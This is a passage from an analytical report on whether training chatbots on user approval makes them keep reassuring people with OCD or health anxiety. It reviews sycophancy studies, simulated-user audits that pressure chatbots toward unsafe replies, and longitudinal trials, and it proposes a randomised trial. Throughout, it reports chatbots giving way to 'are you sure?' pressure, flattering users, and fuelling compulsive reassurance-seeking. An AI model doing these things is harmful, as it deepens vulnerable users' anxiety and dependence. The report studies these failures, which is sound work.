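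Ten minutes later he asks whether it would be different if he had rinsed the plate only once. Then he asks about a smaller child and a different brand, and whether the chatbot is sure. By midnight he has asked 30 times, and each time the chatbot has patiently and correctly told him that his daughter is safe. All 30 replies would pass a test for false agreement, but a therapist would see them as repeated reassurance.

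Daniel's "are you sure?" closely resembles a standard test. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Given that result, a developer would rightly train the chatbot to stand by its answer. Daniel finds it frightening when a chatbot gives way, but standing firm gives him the certainty he keeps coming back for.

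A more helpful reply might even score worse. By the thirtieth message, the chatbot could say that it can see how distressing this is, that Daniel already has his answer, and that he can cope with the doubt until morning. This resembles what parents learn to say in the SPACE programme. But the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used marks a reply as inappropriate agreement when it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, so it could penalise a reply that deliberately doesn't correct Daniel's false claim. Training a chatbot to do well on such a test might make it more reassuring, though nobody appears to have checked.

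Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly, to include replies that validate the user while rejecting what the user literally said. For example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". This definition comes close to reassurance, and it would include a chatbot that comforted someone who had behaved badly. But Daniel has done nothing wrong, so telling him so is warranted. The thirtieth answer is harmful only because of the 29 before it, which a test of single replies doesn't account for.

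Shapira and colleagues derive a way to stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would produce. A developer could in principle limit reassurance in the same way. As with the penalty in the toy model, the hard part would be preserving the first answer, which Daniel needed.

None of these experiments measured how often a model reassures anxious users before and after approval training, and no other known experiment has. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one with thumbs-up data and one without, and having simulated users bring both copies the same fear repeatedly. It could then count how often each copy reassured the user at the first, fifth and thirtieth request. If approval training encourages harmful reassurance, both copies should answer the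 first request about equally well, but the copy trained on thumbs-up data should keep reassuring users for longer.

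## How current chatbots respond to people seeking reassurance

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence is how finished chatbots reply to anxious people. These replies can show whether chatbots keep reassuring people like Daniel after repeated requests, but not which part of the training produced that behavior. If chatbots already stopped after a few requests, it would matter less what approval training rewards.

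### What people with OCD report

Barkhuff searched a popular Reddit forum about OCD for posts containing "AI" or "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance and took the first 100 that qualified. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it would destroy the world. Compulsions people carried out with AI appeared in 31, and 38 covered other matters, including many warnings not to use ChatGPT for reassurance. A few posts fell into more than one group.

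The compulsions took three forms. Some people asked for reassurance, for example about a possible pregnancy. Some confessed things to the chatbot, hoping to hear that what they had done was acceptable. Others had it make decisions for them, such as what to study at university. Many called their own behavior reassurance seeking and asked the forum how to stop.

Some people had started going to the chatbot for reassurance instead of family and friends. One person guessed that they asked ChatGPT about decisions because they would otherwise keep asking their parents. Another joked that their friends probably thought they had gotten better, because they now told ChatGPT their strange thoughts instead. Relatives who no longer hear the questions could easily mistake this for recovery, and so could a researcher using the Family Accommodation Scale, since the score would fall even if the person asked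 as often as before.

Barkhuff found no consistent pattern in how chatbots replied. The replies included the refusal and the encouragement of compulsions mentioned earlier. The effects people described varied too. One person wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. Another had become more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT and wondered whether it was the cause. A third got a new worry from an AI answer they hadn't asked for, which appeared above their web search results, and then asked for reassurance about that worry.

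People who are unhappy with a habit are more likely to post about it, so the 31 posts don't show how common the habit is among people with OCD. Barkhuff sorted all the posts alone and analysed only what users wrote about their conversations, not the conversations themselves. Barkhuff also reworded the quotations to protect the writers' privacy. The paper gives January 2025 as the collection date, but 60 of the posts are from 2025 and seven are from 2026, so January 2026 is more likely. The oldest post is from 2021, so the replies came from many versions of these products.

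Reassurance seeking can also be hard for a chatbot to recognise. Armstrong's patient would ask ChatGPT whether an email read as aggressive, have it revised, and then ask "How about now?" This looks like ordinary editing. She also asked it to predict the outcome of her graduate school applications, and found it hard to stop even though this increased her distress.

*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026), an interview study of 24 adults who said they had OCD, shows how much some people with the condition value reassurance. Most participants accepted AI as a tool for clinicians but not as a replacement for them, and one thought it could write scripts for ERP exercises. They wanted reassurance from a human. During a flare-up, one found it "very reassuring" to hear from an expert that a symptom did not mean they were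 insane.

Frank cautions that the disorder itself may have led participants to value reassurance so highly. If so, people with OCD may also give high ratings to chatbots that reassure them. But the interviews took place between May and December 2024 and were about digital health technology in general. Only one planned question was about AI, specifically clinicians using it to guide treatment. The study therefore describes what patients want from care but didn't examine how chatbots treat them.

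### An audit with simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested chatbots directly. Their method, called SIM-VAIL, uses one language model to play a vulnerable user and another to judge the chatbot's replies. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each also had one of six aims:

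- to have a belief confirmed
- to get reassurance or support for avoiding something
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to get permission for a risky act, or help with it
- to have symptoms played down
- to have symptoms treated as admirable

Combining these gave 30 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all of them, with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for 810 in total. A conversation lasted up to ten exchanges, but the simulated user could end it earlier if the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions related to mental health, including sycophancy, encouraging dependence, taking part in reassurance loops, and overall concerning behaviour.

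To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the reply. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated scores, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The automated scores therefore matched the doctors' ratings at least as well as the doctors' ratings matched each other, though neither correlation is high. A psychiatrist on the research team also scored a third of the full conversations, and those scores matched the automated ones more closely, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

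Overall concern was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Among the six aims, it was lowest for reassurance and avoidance. The profile most like Ruth and Daniel combined OCD with this aim. This user asked for guarantees that a feared thing would not happen, and asked again whenever the doubt returned. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed the profile to draw chatbots into a loop of reassurance, but it was not among those that produced the most concerning behaviour.

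Chatbots did worse with two other OCD profiles. One user wanted help making checking or cleaning rituals more efficient. The other told the chatbot how calming its reassurance was and hinted at needing to come back whenever anxiety rose. Weilnhammer and colleagues classed this second user as seeking dependence, but a therapist would also see someone seeking reassurance who has openly described the habit. The chatbots therefore did worse with a user whose reassurance seeking was more obvious.

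The low average for reassurance and avoidance is also limited evidence that chatbots handle repeated reassurance-seeking well, because that aim included very different requests. The depressed user wanted to hear that it was fine to cancel plans and skip therapy, and the manic user wanted to hear that sleep and medication were unnecessary. A chatbot can do well by disagreeing with both of them and still answer Daniel's question 30 times.

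Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, though more gradually with OCD than with mania or psychosis. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than when the original reply stayed, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading. This suggests that a chatbot's early replies influence its later ones, although the figure is an average across all the vulnerabilities and not specific to OCD.

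Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst, with the highest score. Since Sonnet 4.5 had also simulated the users, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They concluded that favouritism did not explain its lead, but they did not retest the other chatbots, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

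### Why the OCD scores were low

Every chatbot scored low when the simulated user had OCD, more likely because of something about those conversations or the way the judge scored them than because companies trained their models to handle OCD well. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved badly with most other simulated users but scored close to the other chatbots when the user had OCD, which careful safety training at a few companies wouldn't explain. The improvement between versions does fit the training explanation, as does the refusal that one of Barkhuff's posters described.

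One possible explanation is the overall score the researchers used to compare groups of users. Its examples of concerning behaviour include deception, endorsing harmful acts and severe sycophancy. A judge using the same ten points for every condition will reasonably treat telling someone with OCD that "the plate is clean" as less serious than encouraging someone with mania to stop their medication. Users with OCD could then have the lowest score even if chatbots constantly reassured them.

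One of the audit's 13 dimensions measured reassurance loops, such as repeatedly telling someone with OCD that they are completely safe. The doctors' instructions also listed excessive reassurance as a concern. But the doctors saw only one exchange at a time, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had already given the same reassurance many times. The automated scores for individual replies, which the researchers used to measure the rise over a conversation, had the same limitation. Only the scores for whole conversations could reflect earlier answers.

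The instructions also gave the doctors an example of a safe reply. In it, a person has unwanted thoughts about stabbing their girlfriend and asks whether this means they secretly want to do it. The chatbot answers that their distress suggests the opposite and recommends a therapist. This is a good first answer and probably true. If the person asks again every evening, the same answer becomes reassurance, even though it is accurate, but a doctor following the example would still rate it as safe.

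The conversations may also have been too short. When the researchers continued the ones that had stopped early to ten exchanges, the overall score rose by only 0.23 points on average. But this check does not show what would happen at the thirtieth request, or when someone like Ruth opens a new chat each time. The researchers also tested the models without the memory and other features of the products people actually use, so the results may not reflect long-term use like that of Armstrong's patient, who had used ChatGPT for two years.

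Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note in *Technological folie à deux* that some real conversations last for days, which gives a chatbot more time to adapt to what the user has written. In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Spichak (2026) quotes the researcher Wiltsey Stirman, who warns that a chatbot's safeguards "degrade over time" when someone has used it for months. If that is right, tests that last ten exchanges will make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who use them most. But the warning is an expert's judgement, not a measurement of how chatbots respond to reassurance seeking.

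Of these explanations, the scoring has the most support, because it can account for the low scores of every chatbot, including Grok. The audit still counts against the strongest version of the case for harm from approval training, because chatbots responded less dangerously to OCD than to the other conditions, even under pressure from a user designed to make them fail. The results do not rule out a milder harm that builds up through repetition, the kind the toy model describes.

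### Tests of models released in 2026

In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) tested newer models with a scale made for reassurance. Wang collected about 1,900 Reddit posts, used GPT-5.4 to identify those that sought reassurance, and turned 360 of them into messages to a chatbot. The worries concerned health, safety, decisions, relationships and whether the writer was a bad person. Four models each gave one reply to every message, and GPT-5.4 judged which of eight behaviours each reply contained. Wang expects the first four behaviours in the table to keep reassurance seeking going, while the last four might interrupt it.

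| What the reply does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeps the user analysing the worry | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Treats the fear as justified | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| Admits uncertainty or limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Helps the user judge for themselves | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
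| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Turns attention to coping | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

Qwen and Gemma usually gave a firm answer and stopped there. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave less definite answers, but they often asked a question or offered more help. Ruth might go to bed after a firm answer from Qwen and ask again the next day, whereas GPT-5.4's offer of further analysis could keep her up that night. A developer who counted another message within ten minutes as a success would favour GPT-5.4's response.

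Each of the four models seldom pointed out that the user was seeking reassurance, and overall they did so in about a quarter of replies. That is low, given that Wang mostly chose clear examples of reassurance seeking. Many of the health posts said that a doctor had already found nothing wrong, so a chatbot could have noticed the pattern from a single message, without memory of earlier chats.

Wang's scale is strict, however. A 21-year-old who was terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease could not cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly replied that it could not, but the judge marked the reply as giving too much certainty. In another conversation, Claude declined to say whether leaving a partner was a mistake, suggested that the need for outside approval might be part of the problem, and asked what the user's gut told them. The judge marked that question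 as keeping the user engaged, though a therapist might ask it to help someone trust their own judgement.

Wang and the SIM-VAIL team therefore judge calming answers differently. SIM-VAIL gives a calming answer to someone frightened by their own thoughts as an example of safe behaviour, while Wang's test counts a calming and correct answer about ALS as reinforcing the cycle. This difference could explain much of the contrast between their results, so the results don't show that the 2026 models are worse than the earlier ones.

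Three people independently checked whether GPT-5.4 could recognise posts that sought reassurance, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But GPT-5.4 alone judged the replies, including its own. This could have made its replies look better than they were, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models scored their own replies almost a point less concerning than other models did. Wang also tested only one reply per message, so the thesis shows how the models first respond, but not whether they would keep reassuring someone who kept asking.

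Another 2026 study is also limited to first replies. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, with simulated patients who had chronic illnesses. The researchers opened a new conversation for each message because they were studying a patient's first contact with a chatbot, when a reassuring answer is least likely to do harm.

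In *npj Digital Medicine*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) propose that repeated use after that first contact strengthens avoidance and hinders the kind of learning that ERP relies on. They base this on clinical observation and early research, and did not test how chatbots reply. To test their theory, researchers would have to follow the same users over many conversations.

Any such test would also have to record which version of a chatbot people used. Zaboski and colleagues point out that companies can change a product without notice, so two patients who use the same chatbot in the same month may get different treatment. Under their theory, a version that hedges more should do less to keep anxiety going.

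## What happens to users over weeks

The tests described so far examined what chatbots write. Several teams have also followed the same users for days or weeks to learn how repeated conversations affect them. Most participants were members of the general public, and no known trial has measured how often anxious people ask a chatbot for reassurance over time. But some trials recorded both how people rated a chatbot right after using it and how they were doing later, so they can show how well immediate ratings predict later wellbeing.

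### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

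The team made these versions by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes while writing. A multiplier between −1 and +1 set the strength, with negative values subtracting the pattern. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, as they might have if it had only been given written instructions. The team randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or UK politics.

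The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
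| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

The gap in engagingness narrowed because people tired slightly of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies usually train on overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. A company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the warm versions' lead almost threefold, though one that waited until the fourth week would still have picked a warm version. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. If the company had asked how helpful the chatbot was instead of how engaging, the warm versions would have had no advantage even at the start.

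Psychologists distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In this trial, the main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the approaching end of the study may explain part of it.

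The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had increased or decreased. Both increased in 45 percent of people and both decreased in 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. This last group includes people who used the cold versions. Some of its members may also have changed very little, because the researchers placed everyone in one of the four groups and had no separate group for people who had barely changed.

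Warmth itself had a smaller effect. The team expressed it as a number needed to harm, a medical measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. The number was 23 for the warm versions compared with the cold ones, or about four extra people in every hundred with the dependency-like pattern. It was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, it was 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred.

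None of this showed up in participants' emotional health, which the team measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being. The warm and cold groups ended the month with practically the same scores. People who had talked about emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had talked about politics. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the emotional group would score lower than one from the political group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

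That small gap may mean that people who discussed their feelings missed a small benefit, rather than that the conversations harmed them. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed their feelings every weekday, while those who had discussed politics were doing slightly better. This comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

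Ruth's behavior resembles wanting without liking, because she keeps asking even though each answer relieves her for a shorter time. But she returns because of a doubt, while the people in this trial returned because the study required it. Feeling sad about losing a friendly chatbot also differs from needing to know that a mole is harmless.

### Flattery that keeps its appeal

People do not tire of some pleasing qualities in a chatbot. In a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with users, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). A fourth group used no chatbot. Participants in the chatbot groups each had 12 conversations on topics where simple agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting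 sleep.

People who used the agreeable version felt more understood from the start than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the trials used different models and topics, and one tested flattery while the other tested friendliness.

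By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues traced part of the lower satisfaction to these participants feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

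This is a problem for correcting approval training just by collecting ratings later. If a company had asked these users how well the chatbot understood them, their answers would have favoured flattery even more in the third week than in the first. To notice the harm, the company would have had to ask about their friends. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They were no more likely than other participants to give the most useful advice as the reason for their choice.

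A well-liked conversation can also do some lasting good. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 in a group that only completed a survey in the app. They were also less distressed, and the improvement was still present a week later. People seem willing to approve of a chatbot that questions how they see things, at least if it does so kindly.

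### Advice and personalisation

An immediate reaction can also make a conversation look worse than it turns out to be. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

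By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. But 59.5 percent of the hobby group said the same, so some people may have been counting minor suggestions. People with serious problems often followed the advice too, including 62 percent of those who had described their problem as very severe.

Asking for advice lowered people's well-being at first, but two to three weeks later they were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. If the researchers had judged the conversations only by how people felt at the time, they would have preferred the ones about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The researchers also used software to replace harmful advice before anyone saw it. Without that software, about 1 percent of participants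 would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

Some participants talked to a version that had their personal details and their answers to earlier questions. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent without this information) and later reported higher well-being. For Ruth, the useful personal information would be that she had asked about the mole every night for three weeks. But Kirk's team found that letting the model use earlier conversations had no effect on emotional health or on how much people liked the chatbot.

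*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a longer test of personalisation, also produced mixed results. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Users of all three versions felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed.

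After the first session, people with the personalised versions were less willing to follow the advice than those with the ordinary one, the opposite of what Luettgau and colleagues found. Their willingness increased over the five days, fastest in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive when a chatbot they had just started using seemed to know about them.

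The study also measured how comfortable people were seeking advice from acquaintances, friends and experts. Comfort fell among users of the ordinary version and the version with conversation summaries. Users of the questionnaire version remained as comfortable as before about asking friends and experts. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Five days is also too short to show whether any of the changes last.

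### Heavy users and people who choose AI

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied everyday ChatGPT users and volunteers in a trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature for up to three months. Most of these heavy users rarely had emotional conversations, but a small group had them often. Over time, emotional content stayed level or declined for most of them and increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the increase.

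The team recruited 2,539 people for the trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Only 981 finished. At first, Phang and colleagues linked the voice versions with less loneliness and less emotional dependence, after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. Such an adjustment can mislead because the version people receive may affect how long they use it. According to the revised summary of the trial's main report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), neither the version nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

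People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. Ruth would be among these heavy users, but the result does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. Anxiety was not one of the trial's main outcomes. More than 60 percent of recruits are missing from the results, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who lost interest or found the daily conversations unpleasant.

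Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same 28-day trial to study whom people prefer to talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations made participants more inclined to choose AI and less inclined to choose a human, but only if the conversations were personal. In two further experiments, people described a recent emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random after they had said which they would prefer. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

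Participants rated the AI's support above the stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI, though another AI model judged its replies equally empathetic either way. A thumbs-up therefore depends partly on who gives it. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort because they expect to like it will tend to rate its comfort highly, and their ratings make up much of the feedback a company can learn from.

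Chatbots don't necessarily draw people away from each other, though. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one week and after two, the chatbot users wanted to connect with other people more than the word-game players did.

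### Trials that measured anxiety

The most direct evidence on ordinary ChatGPT and anxiety comes from a small pilot trial. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked 60 adults to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, for at least ten minutes three times a week. Another 44 used a therapy app, and 43 used neither. After three weeks, anxiety had fallen by 0.27 standard deviations more in the ChatGPT group than in the group that used neither, but chance could explain the difference. Depression fell significantly on one of two scales.

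Anxiety did not rise in the ChatGPT group, which suggests that talking to a chatbot about worries does not generally make people more anxious. However, the trial was too small to rule out a slight rise. It also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and nine conversations in three weeks are far fewer than someone like Ruth, who asked three times in the first hour, would have.

Trials of chatbots designed for mental health show modest benefits. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review of 18 trials with 3,477 people, in which chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.19 standard deviations. The benefit was greatest at around eight weeks, and no substantial effect remained at a three-month follow-up. This fading doesn't mean the chatbots did harm, but it shows that a trial's result can depend on when researchers measure it. A review of trials in young people, *Effectiveness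 of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, found no significant effect on generalised anxiety.

A few trials did recruit people for their anxiety. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, studied 263 adults who received feedback from either an AI or a human during an online course of therapy. Psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a therapy app with a digital workbook over six weeks in 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. Both trials were designed to test ways of delivering a treatment, not what happens when a chatbot answers the same fear every night.

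The closest thing to a record of what happens over weeks comes from one person. *Can I Trust My Body?* covers 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms that its lead researcher, who has panic disorder, documented over three years. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He classified 792 of its replies by their main purpose. In 114, ChatGPT was mainly reassuring him, but in 97 it was mainly trying to interrupt his habit of checking his body.

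In one conversation, he sent ChatGPT a blood pressure reading and asked whether it was dangerous. ChatGPT told him that one reading did not establish an emergency. When he measured again, it began to ask why. He then reported a reading that was "finally" normal, and it told him to stop checking. He revealed only afterwards that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. The conversation ended with ChatGPT's advice to stop, so it is unclear whether he did.

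His full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, although milder episodes continued. He was also seeing a counsellor every month and taking medication for most of that time, so ChatGPT may have helped, hindered or made no difference. He did all the classifying himself. Still, his record is unusual because it covers what happened before and after the conversations, including whether he called someone, took medication or went to hospital.

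### The missing trial

A randomised trial could show whether repeated reassurance from a chatbot makes anxiety worse. Researchers would recruit adults who have been diagnosed with OCD or health anxiety by a clinician and who already take the same worry to a chatbot several times a week. Unlike the simulated users in an audit, these people could get better or worse. Some would be in therapy, and because exposure and response prevention (ERP) teaches people to go without reassurance, the researchers should divide those in therapy evenly between the groups.

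Both groups would use the same chatbot, which would remember their earlier conversations. For one group, it would answer a worry every time the user raised it. For the other, it would answer each worry fully once, and again whenever the user had new information, but otherwise offer support without repeating the answer. It would be equally friendly to both groups, so any difference between them would come from the repeated answers.

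| What Ruth writes | Version that always answers | Version that answers once |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether her mole is cancer | Says that it sounds harmless and which changes a doctor should see | Gives the same reply |
| Asks again eight minutes later, in new words | Tells her again that nothing she has mentioned suggests cancer | Says that doubt is unpleasant, reminds her that she has an answer and expresses confidence that she can leave it until morning |
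| Writes that the mole has started to bleed | Tells her to have a doctor look at it soon | Gives the same reply |

The middle row would be the hardest to get right, because a rephrased question sometimes contains a new symptom. Before the trial, clinicians would need to write rules for recognising a repeated question, and then check a sample of conversations. They should tell all participants at the start that the chatbot may stop answering repeated questions, much as parents in the SPACE programme explain their plan to the child. Participants would probably guess which version they had, so the people assessing their symptoms should not know which version it was.

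Participants would rate each reply and report their distress before and after it, which would supply the approval signal. The researchers would also count how often each worry came back, including when participants took it to relatives, doctors, search engines or other chatbots, so that someone who had only moved their questions elsewhere wouldn't appear to have improved. The main outcome would be symptom severity after 12 weeks, assessed again three months later. Sleep, daily functioning and delays in getting medical care would also matter, since a chatbot that discouraged questions could lead someone to ignore a real illness.

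The SPACE programme lasts twelve weeks. With the toy model's original numbers, that is also long enough for supportive replies to overtake reassuring ones, even for someone whose worry returns only once a week. The number of participants the trial would need depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect.

If the version that always answers got better ratings in the first week but left people with worse symptoms after 12 weeks, the case against approval training would be much stronger. If symptoms were the same in both groups, there would be little reason to withhold answers that people find comforting. The result could also differ between OCD and health anxiety, so the trial should include enough people with each to compare them.

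Some participants would dislike the version that answers once and would stop using it. The researchers would have to keep assessing them, because those who stayed might be the ones who tolerated uncertainty best.

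## What training on later outcomes would require

The missing trial would compare two ways of replying. To train a chatbot on later outcomes, a developer would also have to turn what happened to Ruth over several weeks into a score for particular replies, called a delayed-outcome signal. Collecting it requires a good measure, users who are willing to keep answering, and a way to tell which replies made a difference.

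### What to measure

A symptom questionnaire is the natural place to start. The GAD-7, commonly used for anxiety, has seven questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. Questionnaires on OCD or health anxiety would suit Ruth better, because she may be calm all day and still check her mole every night. For studies of well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest established scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and measures specific to the behaviour being studied. The specific measures matter more here, since Ruth could be content with her life in general despite the checking.

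| Measure | What it could show about Ruth | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score | Whether her fear of cancer has eased | One bad week can raise it |
| Time spent seeking reassurance | Whether the habit is shrinking | It falls if she asks her sister instead and nobody counts that |
| Avoidance | Whether she puts off skin checks or covers her arm | Avoiding doctors can look like needing them less |
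| Regret | Whether she is glad, looking back, that the chatbot kept answering | She doesn't know how the other reply would have turned out |
| Daily functioning | Whether she sleeps, works and sees friends | It changes for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot |

Companies already record return visits, but these are a poor substitute for these measures because Ruth's nightly returns would count as a success. Han and colleagues hope to extend their training on hearts to "long-term satisfaction metrics like retention, engagement, and trust".

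Search engines have had a similar problem. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's Bing show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. The team concluded that Bing should aim for fewer queries per session, but only if users finish what they came to do, since they may also search less because they gave up. It also concluded that Bing should aim for more sessions per user, because satisfied people return. Counting sessions works for a search engine, but people with OCD also return to a chatbot when they are not satisfied.

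Rewarding a chatbot when Ruth comes back less often would be no better. She may return less because the doubt no longer troubles her, or because the chatbot was unpleasant and she now asks someone else, so a chatbot could earn the reward by being rude. Return visits are informative only alongside a measure of how she is doing.

### When to ask, and whom

A questionnaire sent too early will favour the same reply as the thumbs-up. In the toy model, reassurance leaves the user less distressed than the supportive reply in each of the first three episodes, and equally distressed in the fourth. If the worry returns every night, the results would already favour the supportive reply after a week, but if it returns once a week, they would favour reassurance for most of the first month. Since users differ in how often they worry, the developer would have to send the questionnaire more than once.

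Answering questionnaires takes effort, and people tire of it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research platform for news recommendation that sends its unpaid volunteers a short survey every week and rotates the topics over five weeks. A chatbot company could likewise ask about sleep one week and reassurance the next.

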